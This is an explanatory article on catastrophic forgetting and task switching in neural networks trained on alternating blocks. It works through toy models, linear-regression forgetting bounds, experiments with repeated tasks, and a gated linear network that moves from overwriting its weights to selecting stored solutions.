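# Catastrophic forgetting and flexible task switching in neural networks trained on alternating tasks

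## What happens when a network is trained on tasks in alternating blocks?

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of a neural network's performance on an earlier task caused by training on a later one. In the usual demonstration, a network learns task A, then task B, and by the end it fails at task A. Alternating training continues by switching back to task A, then to task B, and so on. Each time a task returns, the network may relearn it from scratch or reuse a solution it has kept, depending on the network's design and the training schedule.

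A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A task is a mapping from inputs to correct outputs, such as from pictures of handwritten digits to the digits' names, and learning a task means finding weights that make the network produce the correct outputs. Training measures the mismatch between the network's outputs and the correct ones with a loss, a number that is zero when every output is right and grows as the outputs get worse. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Theorists who treat training as continuous in time often use the inverse of the learning rate, called the time constant. Weights change faster when the time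 constant is smaller.

A block is an unbroken stretch of training on one task, and its duration is the block length. At a task switch, one block ends and a block of another task begins. Unless the experimenter adds a signal, the only sign of the switch is that outputs that were right are now wrong. Gradient descent then lowers the loss on the new task's examples. Because the old task's examples are absent, nothing holds the weights near the values that solved it. As van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) explain in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, the steps that help the new task will probably move the weights away from those values.

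### History of the finding

A network trained on one task and then another can lose the first entirely, as Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989. They trained a network on 17 sums containing a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got all of them right, then trained it on 17 sums containing a two. According to French's (1999) review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. Researchers had expected some interference, but not much. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. People who learn one list of word pairs after another also forget some of the first list, but gradually, so McCloskey and Cohen called the network's forgetting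 catastrophic. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in network models of human memory. According to French, both papers attributed the forgetting to the network's use of a single set of weights for everything it learns, which also makes such networks useful because it lets them generalise to new inputs.

### Is the network too small?

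In the standard demonstrations, the network has enough capacity for both tasks, so limited capacity does not explain the forgetting. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network learns both tasks when training is interleaved, with the tasks mixed from trial to trial.

Catastrophic forgetting also occurs in language models. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on four exercises in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing their digits, sorting their digits, and adding them modulo 1000. Accuracy on the earlier exercises collapsed as the model learned each new one. The collapse disappeared when the researchers froze a copy of the model before each new exercise, used it to generate examples of the old ones, and included those examples in the training. Model size matters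 at the extreme. A model with six million weights that had already trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a model with spare capacity could improve its Spanish without harming its English.

Interleaving and self-generated examples both reduce forgetting by keeping the old task in the training data. In blocked training, the old task is absent until the current block ends.

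### One weight that follows two targets

The smallest network that can forget has a single weight *w*, and its output is *w* itself. In blocks of task 1 the correct output is +1, and in blocks of task 2 it is −1. With the loss ½(target − *w*)², gradient descent in continuous time becomes

τ d*w*/d*t* = target − *w*,

where τ is the time constant. The right-hand side is the remaining error, so the weight moves quickly while it is far from the target and slows down as it gets close. The error shrinks exponentially: after a time *t* it equals its starting value multiplied by e^(−*t*/τ).

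In the first block, *w* starts at 0 and the error starts at 1, so the error takes τ × ln 10, or about 2.3 time constants, to fall to 0.1. If the blocks are long enough for *w* to settle, *w* is at +1 when the task switches. The new target is −1, so the error is 2. The error reaches 0.1 when 2e^(−*t*/τ) = 0.1, which gives *t* = τ × ln 20, or about 3.0 time constants. At the next switch, *w* is at −1 and the target is +1, so the error is again 2 and recovery again takes about 3.0 time constants.

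The network learns no faster in block 200 than in block 2, because the current value of *w* is its only record of past training, and that value at the end of a block doesn't depend on how many blocks came before. Both blocks are slower than block 1, where *w* started at a neutral value instead of a wrong one. A higher learning rate would speed up every recovery by the same factor, but the network still wouldn't get faster with practice.

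Shorter blocks don't help either. With blocks of length *T*, the weight ends up swinging between +*a* and −*a*, where *a* = tanh(*T*/2τ). When each block lasts five time constants, *a* is 0.99, so the weight nearly reaches each target. When each block lasts one time constant, *a* is 0.46, and the network forgets less because it has learned less, with the weight never coming within half a unit of either target.

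The ratio *T*/τ, the learning rate multiplied by the block length, matters in deeper networks too. Skriloff (2026), in *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks*, calls it the reach because it indicates how far the weights can move in one block. In 9,720 runs, Skriloff trained networks on pairs of true-or-false labellings of the same 128 inputs and measured how far performance on the first labelling swung over a full cycle. On a logarithmic scale, the learning rate explained about 22% of the variation in that swing and the block length about 13%. The share of inputs on which the two labellings disagreed explained about half.

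### A second weight and a selector

Suppose the network instead has two weights, one at +1 and the other at −1, and a selector that determines which one supplies the output. When training switches from task 1 to task 2, the output is wrong by 2, as before, but the network corrects this by moving the selector from the first weight to the second, without changing either weight. When task 1 returns, the selector moves back.

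The recovery time now depends on the selector's time constant, which can be short while the weights remain slow and stable. The gain looks trivial in an example this small, since one selector is no easier to change than one weight. It becomes substantial when a task's solution consists of thousands or millions of weights, because relearning them all takes a lot of data, whereas a few examples may be enough to identify which of two stored solutions fits. Switching can also get faster with practice. In the early blocks, neither weight holds a finished solution, so the network has to learn slowly. Once both solutions are in place, only the selector has to change.

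All of this assumes that the two weights hold different values. If both followed the current target, the selector would be choosing between two copies of the same answer, and the network would behave like the one with a single weight. The hard part is getting the weights to differ, which a selector alone does not guarantee.

In the forgetful regime, a network adapts to each task switch by overwriting the weights it used for the previous task. In the flexible regime, it keeps a solution for each task and adapts mainly by selecting among them, although training continues and the stored weights still drift a little after each switch. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024) introduced these terms in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*. They produced both regimes in a small gated linear network that received no label for the current task and no signal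 when it switched.

Halfway through a block of task 2, the two regimes can look identical because both networks answer −1 and would have an error of 2 if tested on task 1. The difference becomes visible when training returns to task 1.

Selection also works on harder inputs than single numbers. The network in *Sparks of cognitive flexibility* (2025) classifies a stream of images by whether they fit a hidden rule, which changes every 800 images. Errors trigger updates to a small internal context state, which shifts the network's attention to other features of the image. After enough exposure to the task, these updates restore the right responses without further changes to the weights.

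### Compatible and conflicting tasks

How much a network needs a selector depends on the tasks. Tasks are compatible when one fixed set of weights can solve them all. Two tasks conflict when they require different outputs for the same input, so no fixed set of weights can solve both unless the input also indicates which task is active.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, give an example of compatible tasks in which a self-driving car's pedestrian detector is trained in one country after another. City streets and desert roads look very different, but a single detector could in principle recognize pedestrians in both. Their formal condition is that a single list of weights fits every task exactly. Geometrically, this means that the sets of weights that solve each task share at least one point. The tasks with targets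 +1 and −1 for a single weight are incompatible because no value of the weight solves both.

*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (Ibrahim, 2026) gives a simple example of conflict between tasks. It uses a circuit whose adjustable conductances play the role of weights and whose output is the voltage at one point. Task A asks for an output of 1 when the first of two inputs is on and 0 when the second is on. Task B asks for the reverse. In a representative run, training on task A cut its loss from about 0.41 to 0.081, and training on task B then raised it to 0.494. The circuit was then worse at task A than before any training, much as the single weight starts its second block further from the target than its first. The rise in task A loss varied between circuits and averaged 0.257 over 20 random ones. Ibrahim found no forgetting when the second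 task was identical to the first, and much less than under full reversal when the second task's targets were halfway between task A's targets and their reversal.

Conflict can also be partial, and Skriloff derives how much this limits performance. Suppose the two labellings disagree on a share *r* of the inputs. The best compromise on those inputs is to give each label a probability of one half, which adds a loss of ln 2 per input under either task, so the average loss on each task is *r* ln 2. Skriloff scores performance as e^(−loss), so a perfect score is 1 and the compromise scores 2^(−*r*) on both tasks. This is a distance of √2(1 − 2^(−*r*)) from a perfect score on both, and Skriloff proves that no training schedule can get closer on average. When half the labels conflict, the minimum distance is 0.41. A selector would not reduce it, because the score tests both tasks at the same moment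 and the selector can favour only one answer at a time.

Adding a cue that identifies the task to the input removes the contradiction, because the two tasks then share no inputs. In the small example, let the output be *w* + *vc*, where *v* is a second weight and the cue *c* is 0 in task 1 and 1 in task 2. Task 1 requires *w* = 1, and task 2 requires *w* + *v* = −1. The weights *w* = 1 and *v* = −2 satisfy both, so a network that reached them would make no errors at any later switch.

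Training once on each block does not reach that solution. Suppose both weights start at 0 and have the same learning rate. The first block brings *w* to 1 and leaves *v* at 0, because a cue of 0 gives *v* no influence on the output. In the second block, the output starts at 1 and has to fall to −1. Gradient descent divides the change equally between the weights and stops at *w* = 0, *v* = −1. This solves task 2, but the output for task 1 is now 0 instead of 1. The network has partly forgotten task 1, even though one set of weights could solve both tasks. Repeating the two blocks would reduce this error.

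Larger networks behave the same way. McCloskey and Cohen ran a second experiment in which the same words had different partners in two lists, and an extra input indicated which list was in use. The network learned both lists when they were mixed, but forgot the first almost completely when it learned them one after the other. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) describes a more elaborate design, in which one network receives the task's name and rescales the weights of another network that produces the answers. This design also quickly forgot earlier tasks when it trained on new ones.

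If a cue always identifies the task, van de Ven and colleagues note, an engineer can prevent forgetting by giving each task its own network. The separate networks cannot share what the tasks have in common, however, so each task has to be learned without help from the others. Without a cue, a network has to infer the current task from its own errors.

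## When does repetition alone stop the forgetting?

The network with two weights and a cue, whose output is *w* + *vc*, loses part of task 1 during its first block of task 2, leaving its output for task 1 wrong by 1. Further blocks repair the loss. A second block of task 1 returns *w* to 1 and leaves *v* at −1, so the second block of task 2 starts with half the error that the first did. It ends with *w* = 0.5 and *v* = −1.5, and the output for task 1 is then wrong by 0.5. This error halves with every further pair of blocks and is about 0.002 after ten pairs.

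This network has no selector and keeps no separate copy of either solution. Gradient descent trains it the same way it trains the single weight that swings between +1 and −1 forever. The outcomes differ because the cue makes the tasks compatible, so each block can bring the weights closer to values that solve both. Evron and colleagues proved in 2022 that forgetting fades whenever a linear model cycles through compatible tasks, and they calculated how quickly.

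### Each block moves the weights toward a common solution

A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Evron and colleagues train such a model on one task until its loss reaches zero, then train it on the next without keeping old data or protecting earlier learning. Each task has fewer independent examples than the model has weights, so many settings of the weights solve it. For example, with two weights and one example, the solutions form a straight line.

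Gradient descent changes the weights only along the directions of the current task's inputs, which is why *v* did not change while the cue was 0. Training therefore stops at the solution closest to the block's starting weights, which is their perpendicular projection onto the current task's set of solutions.

Let *s* be a setting of the weights that solves every task. The weights at the start of a block, the weights at its end, and *s* form a right-angled triangle. The starting distance to *s* is the longest side and the ending distance is one of the shorter sides, so no block can take the weights further from *s*. The distance stays the same only if the weights already solve the new task and therefore do not move.

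The essential assumption is that *s* exists. The others mostly set the scale: all weights start at zero, *s* lies within a distance of 1 from that starting point, and the inputs are small enough that moving the weights never changes a task's outputs by more than the distance moved.

Evron and colleagues define forgetting after *k* blocks as

F(*k*) = (1/*k*) Σ ‖*X*ₜ*w*ₖ − *y*ₜ‖², summed over the blocks *t* = 1 to *k*,

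where *w*ₖ is the list of weights after block *k*, and *X*ₜ and *y*ₜ are the inputs and correct outputs of the task in block *t*. In words, F(*k*) is the squared error that the current weights make on the task from each block so far, averaged over all the blocks. Forgetting is catastrophic, by their definition, if its worst case over all sets of compatible tasks does not approach zero as training continues. This is narrower than the usual meaning. A network that fails completely at task A after the first switch, but recovers over the next thousand blocks, does not qualify.

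### The effect of similarity between two tasks

Suppose there are two tasks with one example each, and the two inputs have length 1 and an angle θ between them. With two weights, the solutions of each task form a line, and the lines cross at *s* at the same angle θ. After the first block, the weights lie on the first line at some distance *D* from *s*. Each later block projects them from one line onto the other, which multiplies their distance from *s* by cos θ. After *k* blocks, the distance is *D* cos^(*k*−1) θ.

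The loss on the other task is the squared distance from the weights to that task's line, which is

*D*² sin²θ cos^(2(*k*−1)) θ.

F(*k*) is half of this after complete cycles, because it also includes the current task, whose loss is zero. The example with the cue fits the pattern. Its inputs, (1, 0) and (1, 1), are 45 degrees apart, so the squared distance to *s* halves with each block, and the error halves with each pair of blocks.

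The table gives the loss on the other task for three angles, with *D* = 1.

| Blocks trained | 10° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.000003 |
| 100 | 0.0015 | about 10⁻³⁰ | about 10⁻⁶⁰ |

After one block of each task, forgetting is greatest for the pair at 45 degrees and least for the pair at 10 degrees. After ten blocks, the order is reversed. This reversal follows from the two factors in the formula. The factor sin²θ measures how much a given distance from *s* harms the other task, and it is small when the tasks are nearly the same. The cosine factor measures how much of that distance remains after each block, and for similar tasks nearly all of it does. Similar tasks therefore cause little forgetting at first, but repetition removes it slowly. There is no forgetting at 0 degrees, where the inputs are identical,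 or at 90 degrees, where training on one task has no effect on the other.

The angle with the most forgetting after *k* blocks satisfies sin²θ = 1/*k*. It is 45 degrees after two blocks, about 18 degrees after ten and about 6 degrees after a hundred. The loss at that angle is roughly 1/(*ek*), where *e* is about 2.72, so the network forgets less and less even on the worst pair of tasks. The weights may still be far from *s*, because projecting between two nearly parallel lines moves them toward it very slowly. Older work on repeated projections mostly measured the distance to *s*, for which no general guarantee is possible. Evron and colleagues could give a guarantee because they measured the loss instead.

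Tasks with many examples have several angles between them, called principal angles. The same formula applies, and the angle that produces the most forgetting sets the limit.

### Guarantees for longer sequences

A long sequence of compatible tasks can still cause almost complete forgetting if no task ever returns. If the solution line turns around *s* by one degree with each new task, it is perpendicular to the first line after 90 turns. Each projection shortens the distance to *s* by only 0.015%, so 98.6% of the distance remains. All of that remaining distance is error on the first task, so the loss on that task is 97% of its maximum. Evron and colleagues built a sequence in which most tasks lie close to the first and the last is almost perpendicular to them. The average forgetting in this sequence approaches its maximum as the number of tasks grows.

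Repeating the tasks in a fixed cycle rules this out. With three or more tasks, and after more cycles than there are tasks, forgetting is at most about

*T*² min{1/√*k*, *d*/*k*}.

Here *T* is the number of tasks (in the one-weight example it was the block length), *k* is the number of blocks so far, *d* is the number of weights, and "min" selects the smaller of the two terms. The first term does not depend on the size of the model. The second is smaller only once *k* exceeds *d*², which is a million blocks for a model with a thousand weights.

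These worst-case limits are loose. Evron and colleagues also proved that some sets of tasks cause forgetting of at least *T*²/(24*ek*). For ten tasks and a target of 0.01, the hardest cases need at least 150 blocks by this lower bound, while the size-independent upper bound guarantees reaching the target only after 100 million.

If each block instead uses a randomly chosen task, the expected forgetting is at most about *d*/*k*, whatever the number of tasks. In a demonstration with 128 single-example tasks, chosen to be hard for a fixed cycle, random order led to less forgetting than the cycle did.

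A limit that grows with *d* is of little use for models with billions of weights, and later work has mostly tried to remove the dependence on *d*. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) showed that fitting one task completely has the same effect as a single step of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one randomly chosen piece of the data at a time, on a modified loss. They then used existing methods for analyzing that algorithm to obtain a limit proportional to 1/*k*^(1/4) for tasks in random order, regardless of model size. Attia and colleagues improved it to 1/*k*^(1/2) in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025), and Dereziński and Dong (2026) reached 1/*k*^(3/4) in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*.

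No proof can guarantee that forgetting falls faster than 1/*k* for every pair of tasks, because for some pairs it falls at that rate. The average of the weights over all blocks achieves 1/*k*, but it is not known whether the final weights always do. Dereziński and Dong can raise their exponent from 0.75 to 0.751, but their method fails at about 0.753.

Evron and colleagues also proved in their 2025 paper that repetition is not always necessary. If *T* compatible tasks arrive in random order and each appears only once, the expected forgetting still shrinks as *T* grows, at least as fast as 1/*T*^(1/4). Order matters in the rotating-line example, which causes severe forgetting only because neighbouring tasks are one degree apart. Shuffling the same 90 tasks puts large angles between neighbours, and each large angle removes much of the remaining distance to *s*.

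For fixed cycles, Evron and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Kong and colleagues showing that forgetting is at most about *T*³/*k*, again regardless of *d*. In the example with ten tasks, this lowers the number of blocks needed for the guarantee from 100 million to roughly 100,000.

Yu and Diakonikolas (2026), in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, analysed the case of one example per task. Training then follows the same steps as the Kaczmarz method, a 1937 algorithm for solving systems of linear equations. Their limit shrinks as the angles between the examples approach right angles. Whether a fixed cycle or random order works better depends on the tasks. If all the examples are perpendicular, one cycle solves every task. With ten such tasks, that takes ten blocks, whereas random draws need about 29 blocks on average before every task has appeared once.

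### Conflict and curved solution sets

When two tasks conflict by requiring different outputs for the same input, their solution lines are parallel, so there is no *s* to approach. Every block therefore moves the weights across the same gap, just as the single weight swings between +1 and −1.

Three tasks can also conflict when every two of them are compatible. For example, their solution lines in a plane may cross in pairs to form a triangle, with no point common to all three. Training on the tasks in a cycle then brings the weights into a fixed loop around the triangle. If the sides all have length 1, the loss on the next task at each switch settles at 1/3. Repetition removes the forgetting that comes from the starting point, but not the forgetting that comes from the conflict.

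In deep networks, repetition may not stop the forgetting even when the tasks have a common solution. Very wide networks can behave almost like linear models, as Evron and colleagues note, but in general the solutions of a task form a curved set. Two curved sets may come close without touching in one place and meet in another. Projecting back and forth between them can then trap the weights where the sets only come close.

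In *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026) extended the projection argument to classifiers of any depth in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Training includes a vanishingly small penalty for moving away from the previous weights. They proved that forgetting fades under cyclic and random task orders if the weights start close enough to a solution shared by all the tasks and the solution sets are regular enough there. If the weights start farther away, forgetting can be catastrophic even in a model with four weights and two compatible tasks.

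### Ordinary networks on returning tasks

Theory therefore does not settle whether repetition reduces forgetting in a deep network that starts from random weights. Experiments since 2019 suggest that it often does, although some give the network more help than others.

In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, Davidson and Mozer (2019) trained an image network on ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a red object. Part of the input identified the question, so the tasks were compatible. Each of the ten training episodes introduced one new question. Half of the examples in an episode were about the new question, and the rest were divided equally among the old ones. The episode ended when the network scored 95% on every question introduced so far.

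Over 180 runs, an old question needed steadily less retraining the more times the network had practised it. The exception was the first switch, when learning the second question interfered so much with the first that relearning the first took longer than learning it originally had. By the last few episodes, the first question needed almost no retraining.

Because the old questions stayed in the training data, this was closer to interleaving than to alternating blocks. To measure forgetting separately, Davidson and Mozer copied the network at the start of each episode and trained the copy on the new question alone. Accuracy on the old questions fell exponentially toward the 50% expected from guessing, but more slowly for questions the network had practised more often. Questions introduced later were also generally forgotten more slowly, even after the same amount of practice.

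Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions About Catastrophic Forgetting*, removed the old examples and used much longer sequences. In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish five kinds of photograph, then trained on unrelated tasks with scrambled images, returning to the original task every few tasks. Its accuracy on the original task collapsed between visits and showed no sign of improvement. But its accuracy after a single pass through the original task's training data rose from visit to visit, and rose faster when the visits were more frequent.

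Immediate accuracy also rose when the sequences were long enough. In further experiments, each task trained a network to distinguish a few randomly chosen classes of image, and the test covered all the classes. The first few tasks produced no lasting gain, but over 500 tasks with handwritten digits, most versions of the training method approached the 99% accuracy of a network trained on all the digits together. The result held for several kinds of network and several image collections.

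The network was much more accurate on classes that returned more often. In a dataset with 100 classes of photos, classes that appeared in at least 1 in 10 tasks reached about 41% accuracy after 1,000 tasks. Those that appeared in between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 tasks reached 15%, and rarer ones stayed near zero. Making the network 16 times as wide raised the middle group to 32% but barely helped the rarest.

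The design made retention easier in two ways. Each image kept the same label throughout, so the tasks never conflicted. Most experiments also blocked changes to the output weights of classes absent from the current task. Some versions accumulated knowledge without this protection, but they were more sensitive to the training settings.

Mayo, Scott and colleagues (2023) ran the test closest to plain alternation in *Multitask Learning Via Interleaving*. They divided ten classes of photograph into two tasks of five classes each and trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on the two in turn. The network trained on one task for between one and fifteen passes through its data before switching to the other. The tasks shared all the weights except those of the final layer, where each task had its own outputs and a signal selected which task's outputs to use.

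Across 30 runs, accuracy fell sharply at each switch, and it fell further after longer blocks. The network did not recover rapidly in early blocks, but recovery sped up with practice and became much faster than the original learning. When the researchers extended the training, using blocks of fifteen passes, the network eventually mastered both tasks, though it needed more than twice the training that either task would have needed alone. Accuracy on new images also kept improving, but it still dropped slightly at each switch.

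Mayo and colleagues give an explanation similar to the projection argument. As errors shrink, each block changes the weights less and so disrupts the other task less. The network here uses one set of weights for nearly everything, so faster recovery alone does not show that a network has learned to select between stored solutions.

More recent experiments test repetition less directly. In *Energy Weighted Learning Progress Guided Interleaved Multi-Task Learning* (Say, Ada and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot learned to predict the effects of its actions in several settings. At each step, the system chose which task to train on based on how fast it was improving on each one and how much energy each used. It learned better than a system trained on the tasks one after another. Because the schedule also directed training to the tasks where the system had the most to gain, the improvement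 cannot be credited to repetition alone.

All of these tasks were compatible. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also tested conflicting ones. They trained language models on mathematics problems, either in two consecutive blocks or in a mixture. When the blocks covered different skills, such as algebra and calculus, the mixture gave better results, mostly because blocked training eroded the skill learned first. They then split a single pool of problems at random and trained the models to answer one half in numerals and the other half in words. Models trained on the two schedules solved almost the same number of problems, but the proportion of correct answers in each format differed by 27 percentage points between the schedules, compared with 0.5 points when both halves used numerals. Their linear analysis predicts such a difference, because mixed training settles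 on a compromise wherever the halves conflict, while blocked training fits the last block completely.

Chen and colleagues constructed these conflicts themselves, and each model switched only once, so the experiment does not test repetition. When the researchers cued these large networks by writing the required format into the input, the halves no longer conflicted, and the difference between the schedules fell to 0.1 percentage points.

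## How can one tell overwriting from the selection of a stored solution?

To tell whether a network has kept a solution for each task, a researcher needs to know what the solutions look like and where the network could store them. Sandbrink and colleagues made both known by choosing the matrices that generate the correct answers and giving their gated linear network as many separate sets of weights as there are tasks. They did not assign particular sets to particular tasks.

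### The gated linear network

Each task has a teacher, a fixed matrix that turns a list of input numbers *x* into the correct outputs. Call the teachers *A* for task 1 and *B* for task 2. The network contains matrices of the same shape, called students, which start out nearly empty and learn to match the teachers. A single adjustable number, the gate, multiplies each student's output. A student and its gate together form a path, and the network adds up its paths:

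*y* = Σ *c*ₚ*W*ₚ*x*, summed over the paths *p* = 1 to *P*,

where *W*ₚ is the student in path *p* and *c*ₚ is its gate. With two paths and gates of 1 and 0, the first student supplies the whole output. With both gates at ½, the output is the average of the two students. This is the earlier example of two weights and a selector, with a matrix in place of each weight and a pair of gates in place of the selector.

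Sandbrink and colleagues generate the teachers at random and make each row of *A* perpendicular to the matching row of *B*, so that the teachers' outputs for random inputs are uncorrelated. The tasks conflict because they share inputs and no cue distinguishes them. The best fixed compromise is the average of *A* and *B*. If the teachers are equally large, the average has a quarter of the loss that a network that has solved one task perfectly has just after a switch to the other.

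Gradient descent adjusts gates and students together, at speeds set by two time constants:

τ_c d*c*ₚ/d*t* = −∂*L*/∂*c*ₚ  and  τ_w d*W*ₚ/d*t* = −∂*L*/∂*W*ₚ.

The loss *L* is half the squared error, summed over the outputs and averaged over a batch of examples, plus two penalties on the gates. Each penalty has its own adjustable strength:

½(Σ|*c*ₚ| − 1)²  and  Σ max(0, −*c*ₚ).

The first penalty is zero when the sizes of the gates add up to one, and the second is zero when no gate is negative. In some experiments, the first penalty uses the square root of the sum of the squared gates instead of the sum of their sizes.

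The first penalty fixes the scale of the gates, which the data do not determine. Doubling a gate and halving every weight of its student leaves the output unchanged, so without the penalty a gate of 2 could mean the same as a gate of 1. The second penalty discourages solutions that subtract one student from another. For example, if student 1 is *A* + ½*B* and student 2 is *B* + ½*A*, gates of 4/3 and −2/3 reproduce *A* exactly, although neither student matches it.

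Neither penalty forces the students to differ, because both penalties are zero for two identical students with gates of ½ as well as for two different students with gates of 1 and 0. If the network does divide the tasks between its students, the penalties may still have helped.

### Two tasks in alternating blocks

The main experiment uses two tasks, two paths, 20 inputs and 10 outputs. Each path has one gate and a student with 200 weights. Training runs for 20 blocks of length 1. The time constant is 1.3 for the weights and 0.03 for the gates, so a gate changes about 43 times as fast as a weight for the same gradient. Both gates start at ½ and the weights start close to zero, so at first the paths differ only by small random amounts. Sandbrink and colleagues averaged the results over ten random starts.

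For comparison, they trained the same network with a gate time constant of 1.3, equal to that of the weights, and with both penalties switched off.

In the early blocks, both networks overwrite the previous task's solution. Both students turn toward *A* during a block of task 1 and toward *B* during the next block. The loss becomes low only near the end of each block, and the gates drift without following the task.

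After several switches, one student in the network with fast, penalised gates settles close to *A* and the other close to *B*. When the task switches, one gate opens, the other closes, and the loss falls quickly while the weights barely change. Recovery gets faster from block to block. In the control, both students keep turning toward whichever teacher is active, and recovery does not get faster. The forgetful and flexible regimes can therefore be successive phases of one network's training. Sandbrink and colleagues attribute the change between regimes to feedback in which a difference between the gates increases the difference between the students, and vice versa.

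### Measuring the change

Some of the measures depend on how much of each teacher a student contains. Because the teachers' rows are perpendicular, each row of a student splits into a multiple of *A*'s row, a multiple of *B*'s row and a remainder that training shrinks toward zero. Let *a*₁ and *b*₁ be the amounts of *A* and *B* in student 1, and *a*₂ and *b*₂ the amounts in student 2. A student that copies *A* perfectly has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

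The specialisation score is

*w̄* = ½[(*a*₁ − *a*₂) + (*b*₂ − *b*₁)].

The first bracket measures how much more of *A* is in student 1 than in student 2, and the second how much more of *B* is in student 2 than in student 1. The separation of the gates is *c̄* = *c*₁ − *c*₂. Sandbrink and colleagues also define a score for shared learning, ½[(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)], which is large when the same teacher predominates in both students.

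The table gives the pattern for each regime in its pure form, at the end of a block unless it states otherwise.

| Measure | How to compute it | Forgetful regime | Flexible regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | Training time from a switch until the task loss falls to 0.1 | Does not shorten with practice | Shortens over successive blocks |
| Alignment | Cosine of the angle between each student row and the matching teacher row, averaged over rows | Both students near 1 for the active teacher | Each student stays near 1 for a different teacher |
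| Gate activity | Values of *c*₁ and *c*₂ during training | Both gates stay open | One opens and the other closes at each switch |
| Update size | Square root of the summed squared changes, separately for weights and gates | Large weight changes after each switch | Small weight changes and large gate changes after each switch |
| Specialisation, *w̄* | Formula above | Near 0 | Near 1 |
| Gate separation, *c̄* | *c*₁ − *c*₂ | Near 0 | Near 1 in one task and −1 in the other |
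| Shared learning | Formula above | Near 1 in task 1 and −1 in task 2 | Near 0 |

The students are numbered arbitrarily. If student 1 learns *B* and student 2 learns *A*, *w̄* is −1, but the network is just as specialised. Sandbrink and colleagues therefore match each student to the teacher it most resembles before they average over runs.

### Recovery time is weak evidence

Recovery time is the easiest measure to obtain because it requires only the loss. But comparing the two networks' recovery times is misleading, since one has much faster gates and would adapt differently even if it never stored anything. Whether each network recovers faster with practice is more informative, because a high learning rate alone does not produce that trend.

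Even that trend has other possible causes, such as growth in scale. If a network has a single path with gate *c* and weight *w*, its output is *cw*, and training the weight alone changes the output at a rate proportional to *c*². If the gate drifted from 1 to 2 over many blocks, the output would adapt four times as fast, even though the network still overwrote its only solution at every switch.

Relearning can also speed up because repeated training on compatible tasks moves the network toward a common solution. That cannot explain the speed-up in the main experiment, because *A* and *B* have no common solution, but it could in most experiments with ordinary images or text. Language models also relearn partly forgotten facts faster than they learn new ones. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, estimated that a model needed about 18% fewer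 updates to relearn an invented fact than to learn a new one. The comparison model had seen the same names and answers equally often, but never the fact that connected them. Otherwise, familiarity with the words could have explained the difference. Zhou notes that the result still does not locate the stored information in the model's weights or activity.

The choice of threshold matters too. Just after a switch from task 1 to task 2, the network has to remove *A* from its output and add *B*. It can remove *A* by closing its gates, whatever the students contain. This leaves it with no output and halves its loss from the value at the switch.

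This first drop can be equally fast in both regimes. For a simplified version of the network, with teachers of size 1, the loss initially falls at the rate

Σ[*c*ₚ²|*e*|²/τ_w + (*s*ₚ·*e*)²/τ_c].

Here *s*ₚ = (*a*ₚ, *b*ₚ) lists the amounts of *A* and *B* in student *p*, and *e* = (−1, 1) is the error, in the same units. The first term is the weights' contribution and the second is the gates'. The gate terms add up to 2/τ_c whether the students are perfectly specialised or both copies of *A*. This sum is about 67 with the fast gates of the main experiment. The weights contribute less than 2 in either case.

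The difference appears afterwards. If the students have specialised, the gates can bring in *B*, but if both are copies of *A*, the weights have to learn it. The penalty on the sum of the gates discourages closing both but does not prevent it, and closing both could lower the loss to about half its value at the switch. A threshold therefore has to lie well below half. It should also lie below a quarter, because a network that had settled on the average of the two teachers would reach that level without matching either one.

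### Reading the weights and gates together

The internal measures come closer to the definition of the two regimes, but each of them can mislead if it stands alone.

Gate activity alone can't show that a network is selecting between different stored solutions, because the gates could be switching between two identical students. Measuring alignment shows whether the students differ. But alignment is measured as a cosine, which ignores the size of the weights. A student with tiny weights in the right proportions scores 1, even if it contributes almost nothing to the output. Size also affects how fast the gates change, since the gradient on a gate grows with the size of its student's weights. Sandbrink and colleagues found that the gates changed faster as the students became both larger and better aligned.

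The score *w̄* depends on the size of the weights, so it is sensitive to the free scale between gates and weights. Halving all the weights and doubling the gates would halve *w̄* and double *c̄* without changing any output. The sum of the gates largely fixes this scale in the network with penalties, but nothing fixes it in the control, so the raw values of *w̄* and *c̄* are not strictly comparable between the two networks. Comparing the products *c*ₚ*W*ₚ, which reach the output, would avoid this problem for the gates' effect, and the cosine avoids it for the students.

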